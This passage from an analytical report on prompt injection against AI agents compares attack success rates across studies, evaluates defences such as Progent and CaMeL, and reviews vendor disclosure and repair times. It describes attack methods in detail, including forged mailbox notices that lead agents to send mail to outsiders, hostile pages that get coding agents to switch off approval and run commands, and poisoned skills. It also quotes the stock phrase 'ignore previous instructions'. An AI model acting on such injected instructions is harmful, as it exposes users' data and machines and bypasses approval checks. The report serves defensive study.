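| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

In Gray Swan's published results, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded only 2.3% of the time within fifteen attempts. The attackers, the goals and the number of tries all differ between that test and the one by Kurakin and colleagues, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes to the gap between 2.3% and their 34%. The harmless goals probably account for some of it. A model may refuse to send a tax file to a stranger because it recognises theft, but obey a stranger who asks for a blood pressure entry. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong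 source, so their 34% is not a rate of data theft. They argue that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful whole, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

A model that its vendor leaves unchanged can become easier to attack as better models become available to attackers. The swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 27% of scenarios within 150 tries when a copy of Flash ran it, and in 66% when Gemini 4 Argon ran it. The weaker Gemini attackers almost never beat Argon's own defences, but Argon itself did so in 13% of scenarios.

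The swarm also did better when it could reuse strategies that had worked. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it started with no stored strategies and succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 tries. When it could save each successful strategy for later scenarios, the figure rose to 95%. Attackers who record or share their successes may therefore do much better than results from isolated attempts suggest.

Unlike the contest, the study by Kurakin and colleagues did not test whether attacks that had beaten one model also worked on another. The nearest evidence comes from strategies that the swarm had collected against an older Gemini model. With these, a swarm run by Gemini 3.8 Flash raised its success against Gemini 3.8 Flash itself from 9% to 27%. A swarm run by Argon gained almost nothing from them, since it could find good strategies by itself. The study also did not test how Claude or GPT models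 would fare against the same attacker.

### How much carries over to a live product

Someone attacking a company's assistant works under restrictions that researchers often remove. The table shows what each study did with them.

| Restriction on a real attacker | Nasr and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues | Kurakin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tries | Removed: up to 800 in the search | Removed: participants could keep trying | Removed: up to 320 |
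| Little feedback | Removed: attackers saw the agent's behaviour and, in the search, filter scores | Removed: participants saw the agent's response | Removed: agents saw a score after each try |
| Vendor's filters | Kept where a filter was the defence under test | Removed | Removed in the main tests |
| Monitoring and account bans | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Vendor changes the defence during the attack | Removed | Removed | Removed |
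| Attack must aim at real harm | Mostly kept | Kept | Removed |

Participants in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues also saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the accounting firm would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. This is true of the attacker's knowledge, but a skilled attacker could exceed the rates because they average over experts and beginners. Dziemian and colleagues also turned off reasoning for most models. Kimi K2, the only model they could compare with and without reasoning, resisted slightly better with it on.

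The restriction on tries is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can practise on his own account. He can connect a mailbox he controls, revise an email until the assistant obeys it, and then send the finished version to the firm. Radware developed ShadowLeak through this kind of trial and error.

A vendor that runs the model on its own machines could see attackers practising, though. Hundreds of similar injections from one account ought to stand out, and a ban would at least force the attacker to start again elsewhere. Given the transfer results, detection is more valuable for vendors with robust models, since attackers cannot easily avoid it by practising on a weak open model at home. Sixteen agents using separate accounts would be harder to spot, since each would make only twenty tries. None of the three studies measured how often a vendor notices.

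Feedback probably matters less than the set-up of the search suggests. Real attackers don't see a filter's confidence score, but neither did the contestants in the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, and they still beat the filters. An attacker practising on his own account can see whether the assistant did what he wanted, which is enough to decide what to try next.

Outside filters may do more good. In a small side test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's additional defences switched on. Their swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%), compared with 99% in the main test. But the swarm also used a weaker model, had only 25 tries, and was aiming at AgentDojo's more obviously malicious goals, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the filters. Google is well placed to find out by running a test with the filters on and everything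 else unchanged.

The studies also test a fixed defence, whereas a vendor would keep updating it. Google says that internal and external testers continually look for new attacks on Workspace, its office suite, and that it keeps updating several layers of defence. Such updates could make a working injection useless within days. But the vendor has to discover the injection first, and the ChatGPT cases show that a fix can take weeks even after someone reports the flaw. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually found a working attack in fewer than a hundred tries. If a vendor does not detect an attacker's trial runs, it will probably respond only after the first theft.

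Nasr and colleagues chose not to test defences in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text. The attacks in most of their scenarios would have been certain to fail against these defences, because the outside text could not add a step to the plan. They warn that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

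## Restricting what an agent may do instead of recognising attacks

A rule that restricts an agent's actions can stop a whole class of attacks without recognising any of them, as long as it covers the harmful action. Whoever writes the rule has to decide what the agent needs to do, but doesn't have to predict what attackers will write.

The check also has to come before the action. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports how the security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail. Manus recognised an obvious hidden instruction in an email and warned the user. Salt Labs then sent an email containing disguised, harmless code. Manus ran the code on its server while working out what the email said, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.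 A rule against running code from emails would not have depended on Manus recognising the disguise in time.

### Two ways to attack an invoice payment

An employee of the accounting firm asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from a stationery supplier. The assistant has to find the invoice in the mailbox, read the amount and account number, and make the payment. An attacker could hide an instruction in the invoice to email a client's tax file to an outside address, an action the employee never requested. He could also send a convincing invoice with his own account number, so that the payment she requested goes to him.

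*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like the second attack. A user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the filter PIGuard screened the bill first. PIGuard removed nearly all of a standard injection written as commands to the assistant. It let through a version that looked like an ordinary bill with updated payment details, because no sentence in it read as a command. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

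### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint checks each tool call against a set of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the details of the call, such as the recipient of a message. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code applies the rules, so an attacker cannot obtain an exception through persuasive text.

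A language model writes the first rules from the employee's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. For the invoice, it might allow only a search for mail from the supplier. After the agent finds the invoice, the model can propose new rules that allow a payment of £240 to the account shown. But the model has now seen the invoice too, so an instruction hidden there could lead it to also propose a rule that lets the agent email the tax file.

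Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, to compare the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no tool calls that the old rules blocked. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Under the resulting guarantee, which Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement", the agent's permissions cannot expand without approval.

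This works well against the theft of the tax file. Sending email would require expanding the agent's permissions, and an employee who only wanted to pay an invoice has an obvious reason to refuse.

The false account number is harder to stop. If the initial rules did not allow payments, the employee sees a request to pay a particular account and must notice that it is the wrong one. But the initial rules might allow payment to any account, since she asked for a payment without naming one. Limiting payments to the attacker's account would then count as a reduction in permissions, and Progent would accept it without anyone's approval. The firm could prevent this with a fixed rule that forbids payments to accounts that don't belong to suppliers on its approved list. Progent applies fixed rules first, and task-specific rules cannot override them.

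The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, that the attacker cannot alter the model or its standing instructions, and that every action passes through the checkpoint. The last assumption can fail when a customer adds Progent to a finished product as a proxy, because calls to the product's built-in tools bypass the proxy.

In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, a similar set of tests, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, as they consider these attacks outside Progent's scope.

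These results show how well a language model writes rules for tasks of this kind. They do not measure monotonic confinement, because Progent automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The initial rules, left unchanged, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. With a person reviewing the rules, the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments or accept a malicious address.

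### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, requires a different kind of agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's developers, explains how it works. A planning model receives only the employee's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, has a second model extract the amount and account number from it, and pays. The second model has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against security policies before each tool call.

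The first property is control-flow integrity, which means that text in the invoice can influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows but cannot add a step. An instruction to email the tax file has no effect because the program has no step that sends email. This resembles the parameterised queries that David C described, in that the request fixes the structure and the invoice can only supply values.

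An attacker can still supply the values that fill the plan's blanks. The second model would extract the attacker's account number as readily as the supplier's, and CaMeL would pay the attacker while following its plan exactly. The firm needs a policy on data to prevent this. Because CaMeL tracks where the number came from, the policy could require every account number to come from the firm's supplier list or from the employee. Progent can check the number against a list but does not track its source.

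CaMeL's protection depends on accurate records of where data came from and on the user's own request being trustworthy. An employee who pastes a stranger's email into her request unknowingly breaks the second condition. The CaMeL paper also shows that private data could leak indirectly, for example through an error that an attacker deliberately triggers. The ZombieAgent attack exploited a similar gap in ChatGPT by leaking data through the agent's choice of web addresses rather than their contents.

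Records of where data came from can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted data but included it in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

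The remedy was to send trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a larger set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with the separate channels. The loophole was rare in those tests, but it shows that agents that are secure individually can be insecure when combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues had configured no data policies, and one on recipients might have stopped the email.

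### The cost in completed work

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the CaMeL developers' own figures for OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues tested smaller models on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

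| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

Progent reduced task completion by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and CaMeL reduced it by 25 to 51. A better planning model would probably shrink CaMeL's reduction, since the planner has to write a working program without seeing the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer screen, also found that the planner's quality mattered most. But DeepSeek's model completed the most tasks without a defence and had the largest drop with CaMeL, so general ability is not enough to prevent the loss.

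Both designs did far worse on AgentDyn, a collection of more open-ended tasks. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 46.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.7%, down from 36.7%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 12.7% of cases. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need extensive policies for each group of tasks. They cite AgentDyn's developers, who found that CaMeL allowed no attacks but also completed no tasks on any model they tried.

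In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email about a code repository. The request doesn't say what those instructions are, so a planner that sees only the request cannot write the steps, and the initial rules cannot allow them. A human assistant would read the email and use judgement. CaMeL is designed to stop an email from determining the agent's actions, but here the user wants it to.

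### How Progent fared when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs like CaMeL, and AutoDojo fills part of that gap. In AutoDojo, a language model writes an injection, receives only the number of times it worked, and revises it. It does this six times for each goal, without being told which defence it faces.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences: two that change the prompt, four filters, and four that restrict actions. The table shows results on GPT-4o-mini for the most relevant ones. DRIFT restricts the agent to a planned sequence of actions but has a language model judge whether each action fits the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, came from untrusted content.

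| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ma and colleagues begin their paper by highlighting five defences that did well against the fixed attack, and report that adapting the attack raised its success rate against all of them except Progent. In their full results, adapting the attack did not raise its success rate against CaMeL or ROPE either. Some caution about ROPE is reasonable, since Ma also led the work on it.

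It is generous to say that Progent "held". The adaptive attack succeeded in 30 of 389 cases (7.7%), two fewer than the fixed attack but still a higher rate than against DRIFT. On three of the other four models, adaptation raised the success rate against Progent, most clearly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it rose from 1.5% to 3.6%. The attack search was also run against a version of Progent whose rules came from a different model from the one used in the final test. Ma and colleagues therefore call the results for Progent and DRIFT lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

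Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the agent-security company LaunchSafe, tested Progent with an injection aimed at the model that writes its rules. The injection presented the harmful action as a necessary step someone had already authorised, so that the model would allow it. Both the agent and the rule-writer were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three groups of tasks and three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence. With Progent, a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the new one 2.6%.

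In both evaluations, the adaptive attacks did little or no better against Progent than a fixed one. The exact success rates are not comparable because the evaluations used different models and tasks. In one of the three groups that Narisetty and colleagues averaged, no attack worked even without a defence.

Both attacks were also weak compared with what a determined attacker could do. AutoDojo made six revisions, while the search by Nasr and colleagues could make hundreds of attempts. The LaunchSafe attack used a single handwritten template, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. Their result has not been peer reviewed, and they describe it as consistent with restrictions being harder to beat than filters, but not as proof. Neither evaluation concentrated on attacks that achieve their goal entirely through permitted actions, which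 is the obvious next thing to try.

The evaluations differ more on usefulness. Ma and colleagues found that, under a standard attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 47.6% of users' tasks with Progent and 42.4% without it. With Qwen, Progent lowered the rate from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many model calls. A likely reason is that GPT-4o wrote the rules in the first case and the much weaker Qwen wrote them in the second. A deployer that uses a cheap model to write its rules may find that its agent completes fewer tasks.

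### Harm that the rules allow

Some harmful actions look exactly like legitimate ones. An assistant allowed to pay approved suppliers can pay a false invoice in an approved supplier's name. An assistant allowed to book any hotel within budget can choose an attacker's hotel because of a review the attacker wrote. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope because the agent needs these permissions to do its job.

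Restricting an agent's actions also doesn't make its answers true. A hostile document could lead the assistant to tell the employee that a supplier has changed banks, and she might then update the supplier list herself. The defence would have stopped the assistant from making that change, but the attacker gets the same result through her. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from what it covers, and that such harm will grow as people act on more of what agents write.

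Mistakes in the rules can also let attacks through. On Agent Security Bench, most of Progent's failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The model that wrote the rules had no good way to tell them apart, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Rules written by hand with that knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero. Ma and colleagues say that CaMeL and ROPE likewise resist reworded attacks only if someone has specified their policies correctly.

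Approval is the last safeguard in both designs, and people may start approving requests by habit. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a low burden. At that rate, a firm whose assistants made 1,000 such changes a day would still get 60 requests, nearly all of them legitimate. Narisetty and colleagues argue that approval requests cause fatigue and give attackers a person to deceive, but they did not measure either effect. The zero rate with human review is little evidence against either effect, because Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer.

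### Who writes the rules

The accounting firm can leave a filter almost entirely to the vendor, because hostile emails look much the same at any company. Restrictions, however, depend on facts that only the firm knows, such as which suppliers it uses, how much it usually pays them, which employees may approve a payment, and whether it ever sends tax files outside the company. The firm also has to update the rules when suppliers or staff change, or the assistant will start to block legitimate work and employees will have good reason to ask for looser rules.

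How a person phrases a request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, and in 17.3% where the request specified everything. The 54.2% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 24 cases. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. The firm could still reduce its risk by training staff to name the supplier and the amount instead of asking the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

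Vendors can do much of this work in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that coding agents already come with isolated environments, approval settings and lists of permitted and forbidden commands. The vendor of an office assistant could likewise allow reading by default but require confirmation before the assistant emails someone outside the company or pays a new account. It could also supply templates for common jobs such as paying invoices, with blanks for the firm's suppliers and limits. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode is a blunter version of this idea.

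Customers cannot do all of this without the vendor. CaMeL needs an agent built around it, so a customer cannot add it to a finished assistant. Progent is easier to add, but a firm whose assistant runs on the vendor's servers would still need the vendor to provide a place for the checkpoint. The vendor also designs the approval request. An employee may quickly click through a box that reads only "Allow payment?", but has a reason to phone the supplier if the box shows that the account number came from an email received that morning and differs from the account the firm paid last month.

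## Email and coding agents: weaknesses reported but not fixed

OpenAI and Microsoft eventually fixed the flaws behind the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot described earlier. Both companies have large security teams, and the attacks made news. Researchers who report a flaw to other companies may get no answer, or may hear that the product is working as intended.

### A forged notice about the mailbox

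In 2026, a team of security researchers tested 63 applications that connect a language model to a mailbox. Their attack emails looked like technical notices. Each claimed that a fault in the mailbox was blocking the agent's work and presented the attacker's goal as the repair. For example, a notice might claim that the mailbox was full and that the agent had to back up its messages to an outside address. An agent that acted on this claim would send the mail away to finish the user's task, whereas most prompt injections compete directly with the user's request.

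The researchers first attacked agents they had built using four common frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and six models. The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 73.5%. It succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%). By comparison, four standard injection templates succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time, and the best automated attack succeeded 33.1% of the time. Without the invented fault, the new attack's success rate fell from 73.5% to 23.1%.

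Progent, the checkpoint that compares each tool call with a set of rules, still let 26.7% of these attacks through. That is much worse than in the tests described in the last section, although the models and tasks were different. A rule can permit an action that the agent is taking for a false reason. The researchers' own safeguard checks with the mail provider's server whether the claimed fault exists, then whether the planned action is a sensible response to it. It stopped the attack in all 480 trials. But the researchers designed it for this one attack, and it would not detect a false invoice, which makes no claim about the mailbox.

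They then tested the 63 applications, which they had found by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Using test mailboxes with invented private messages, they hijacked every application with each of the six models. They kept trying each combination until an email worked, and about 54% of attempts succeeded (378 of 696). The sample probably represents small and open projects better than the largest vendors' office assistants.

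The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors, the makers of the 63 applications and the four frameworks. All four framework makers acknowledged it, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVEs. At publication, the flaws that vendors had acknowledged were still unrepaired, including those with CVEs. The researchers describe the other reports as under review or being repaired. Their account of the disclosure gives no dates, so readers cannot tell whether a vendor had ignored the report for months or had just received it.

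They withheld the CVE numbers and the vendors' names to avoid directing attackers to unpatched products. This is sensible, but customers cannot find out whether an application they use is on the list, even if its flaw has a CVE.

None of the four frameworks checks claims about the mailbox by default, so fixing them could help many applications at once. However, each developer would still have to adopt the new version, which a server-side fix would not require.

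### Coding agents and "intended behaviour"

Coding agents write software, edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used agents but did not name them because disclosure was still under way. In five, an attacker could run any command on the developer's machine without the developer's approval. In four, an attacker could also steal files from anywhere on the machine.

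One agent normally asked for approval before running a command, but it kept the approval setting in a file it could edit. A hostile web page could tell the agent to turn approval off and then run the attacker's command. Another agent used the language model to determine whether a command needed approval. The researchers hid an instruction in a file name, the agent included that name in its input, and the model classified the command as needing no approval.

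Lee and colleagues list fifteen issues they reported to vendors, who fixed two and assigned them CVEs. Both were errors in how an agent read commands before running them, a kind of fault that ordinary software has too. Someone else had already reported three more, and the vendor had patched at least one of those. The remaining ten had the status "reported" when the paper appeared in September 2025.

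Vendors also declined to fix some issues that they called intended behaviour. Lee and colleagues left these out of their list and did not say how many there were. They attribute the refusals largely to vendors' rules on what counts as a security flaw, which do not cover attacks that start with something the user does, such as asking the agent to read a web page. Lee and colleagues argue that the harm is severe and that searching the web or copying a public code repository is a normal part of a developer's work.

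The vendors' position is reasonable for some of these attacks. Opening a stranger's project has always been risky, because it can contain code that runs on the developer's machine, and Lee and colleagues concede that it is a strong assumption that the attacker controls the whole project. The vendors' position is much less convincing for web pages, because a developer who asks an agent to read a page has not agreed to run commands written by the page's author. ShadowLeak and EchoLeak also depended on an ordinary user request, and OpenAI and Microsoft treated them as flaws.

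### Which reports vendors accept

A vendor's disclosure policy tells researchers how to report a flaw and which flaws the vendor will consider. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them (36%), and the policies of only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Only 8% of companies that supply models lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science platforms.

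The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some kinds of AI flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendor policies accepted every flaw defined as unauthorised access to data, but only some accepted prompt injection, which is one way to get that access. The wording of a report may therefore affect whether a vendor accepts it. A researcher who has made an assistant leak mail would do better to start the report with the leaked mail than with the injection.

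The policies also give reasons for excluding AI flaws, though not for prompt injection in particular. Eight vendors wanted evidence of real harm, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that results were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI wrote that security issues in models "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This is a fair description of prompt injection, but excluding such reports does not reduce the risk. OpenAI does accept them through a separate, unpaid channel. It also fixed the flaws behind the ChatGPT data thefts, which used a specific path it could close.

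Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into 46 that say how they handle AI flaws, 115 whose policies don't mention them, and 103 that have no reporting channel or reject AI reports. Only seven of those 103 reject AI reports outright. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws sometimes fix them anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had no mention of AI flaws in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Still, such silence makes the outcome of a report hard to predict for researchers deciding whether to spend weeks on a product and for customers deciding whether to buy it. These policies date from 2025 or earlier, and vendors were changing them quickly, so the proportions may have improved since.

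### The same weakness at several vendors

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that all four exposed the same flaw, which appears once an agent can access a user's accounts and take actions. The security firm Adversa AI says the research covered Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors, poisoned memory and browser extensions.

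The firm Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked, so six lines of code could forge the click. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the theft would then be silent.

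The attacker forges a click instead of hiding instructions in text, so this is not quite prompt injection. The attack also requires a hostile extension in the user's browser, and a check on the click should prevent it. Constantin is still right in a broader sense, because Claude for Chrome accepted a forged click as the user's without checking who had sent it, much as the email agents accepted a forged notice as the mail system's.

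An attack called Friendly Fire is clearer evidence that the same weakness affects more than one vendor's agents. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published it on 8 July 2026, according to openmatter's newsletter *Industry Updates*. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a note to a code library's introductory file, suggesting that readers run a script as a routine security check. The script started a hidden program. When a user asked Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, in autonomous mode, to check whether the library was safe, the agent ran the script without asking for approval.

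The same note worked on both vendors' agents and on four models. A patch by Anthropic would not have protected Codex users. Researchers therefore have to report such a weakness to each vendor separately, and the vendors' policies may treat it differently.

### Skills that resist repair

Some flaws come from third-party skills rather than from the vendor or deployer. Skills are packages of written instructions, scripts and settings that an agent can load for a particular job. Anyone can publish one, and the most popular have millions of downloads. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to scan 954 popular skills from the public catalogue skills.sh and flagged 168 of them (17.6%). Three reviewers checked a sample of 100 findings and confirmed 84 by majority. The confirmed findings were mostly careless design, such as running text from a web page as a command,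 and the reviewers did not consider them deliberate attacks.

The scanner also wrote patches. Reviewers assessed complete patches for 75 of the confirmed findings and judged 65 effective. The other ten removed only part of the risk, relied on unenforced instructions, or restricted the skill so much that it no longer worked properly. Nine findings had no complete patch to assess, mainly because two of the skills were very long. The reviewers read the patches but did not run them, so some of the 65 may have broken a function that users need.

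Mecca and colleagues then attacked five of the flagged skills, running each with six models. The attack worked in 13 of the 30 combinations before patching and in 3 afterwards. In one of those 3, the patched skill told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored this and ran the script. In the other two, the patch banned passing on a login code, but it put the ban in the troubleshooting section, which the two models never reached because nothing had gone wrong.

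In all three cases, the patch changed only the advice given to a model. Moving the restriction into a script or the agent's permissions would be more reliable, but the skill's author does not control the agent, and the agent's vendor did not write the skill. A firm using the skill could rewrite it, but would then have to maintain its own version and test whether it still worked.

A firm also cannot rely on the catalogue's safety labels. Three outside scanners had already checked these skills and together flagged 378. Mecca and colleagues' scanner flagged 168, of which only 104 were among those 378. Nobody had established which skills were truly unsafe, so no scanner's results can be treated as correct. A cautious firm could reject every skill that any scanner flagged, but it would lose a large share of the catalogue.

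### How long ordinary software takes

Vendors of ordinary software are not especially quick to fix flaws either. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from November, measured fix times in a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. The programme gives vendors 120 days, which probably helps explain why the median stays just below that. The most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covered only 28 fixed flaws.

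Google fixed flaws in its Chrome browser much faster. Its median time to fix those reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days in 2026, down from 50 days between 2020 and 2023. OpenAI's 81 days to fix ZombieAgent would be fairly quick by the Zero Day Initiative's figures but slow by Chrome's, and Microsoft's four to five months to fix EchoLeak would be slow by either. Unlike Google with Chrome, neither company had to deliver its fix to users' computers.

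A separate median for the agent cases would be misleading, because only a few published cases include both dates, and researchers tend to publicise striking attacks that a well-known vendor has already fixed. The dates also mark different events, since Microsoft's first repair of EchoLeak was incomplete and OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak about a month before it told Radware. A fix also counts as one repair whether it closes one path or a whole group of them.

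The larger difficulty is that unfixed flaws have no repair time. The Zero Day Initiative medians include only fixed flaws, so they omit the worst cases, and this omission matters even more for agents. A median over all reports can be calculated only once vendors have fixed at least half of them. In the *Takedown* study, only five of fifteen reports count as fixed, even if all three duplicates are included. In the email study, the researchers reported no completed fix. Neither group of reports has a median repair time yet, however quickly a few vendors acted.

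The share of reported flaws that vendors ever fix may therefore be more informative than how quickly they fix them. For ordinary software, Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed between 58% and 94% of the flaws reported by programmes that selected and checked their reports carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. The programmes also differed in other ways, such as the severity of the flaws, so the reporting method may not explain the whole gap. The email researchers contacted 67 vendors about the same kind of flaw, so part of the poor response may reflect how small software projects handle any large batch of reports.

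### What refusal and silence add to the risk

When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, customers stay exposed for as long as they use the product, rather than only until a repair arrives. If an attacker has a 1% chance each month of exploiting a flaw at a firm, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 2.7% over 81 days and about 30% over three years (1 − 0.99³⁶). The 1% is invented, and a real attacker's interest would rise and fall, but the comparison shows why a flaw that a vendor calls intended behaviour can contribute more to residual risk than one that takes months to fix.

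If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw and the refusal becomes public, customers can turn off the feature, restrict the agent's permissions or choose another product. When a vendor never answers, the researcher does not know whether a fix is coming, and customers may not know that anyone has reported a flaw. Users of the 63 email applications could not tell from the published study whether their vendor was among the 18 that had acknowledged the problem or the 45 that had not.

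## What one deploying organisation is left with: a worked example

A firm that cannot find out which flaws are open in its assistant still has to decide what the assistant may read and do. For that it needs a rough idea of how likely a successful attack is and how much damage one would do. There is fairly good published evidence on real attack attempts, but little on how often they succeed or what damage follows.

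### Attempts, successes and victims

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, notes to AI summarisers and attempts to make assistants recommend a business. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Some were instructions to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

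Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It does not say how many pages contained them, so the increase in number could be large or trivial. The archive also omits most social media and all email, and email is the accounting firm's main concern.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described thirteen cases in March and concluded that attackers were already using prompt injection in earnest. Some of the cases support this better than others. One was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 injections on the page, meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Another was a blog that told AI systems to print "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 grades each case by what the injection's author intended, because it could rarely see the result, and it knows of no confirmed success against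 a working AI ad reviewer.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten cases found by the security firm Forcepoint. One of them, a page telling agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also in Google's list. Sewani thinks similar wording on several sites is a sign of organised tools, whereas Google mostly saw individual site owners experimenting. Google's search was much larger and is the better guide to the open web. But both searches started from stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a careful attacker would avoid.

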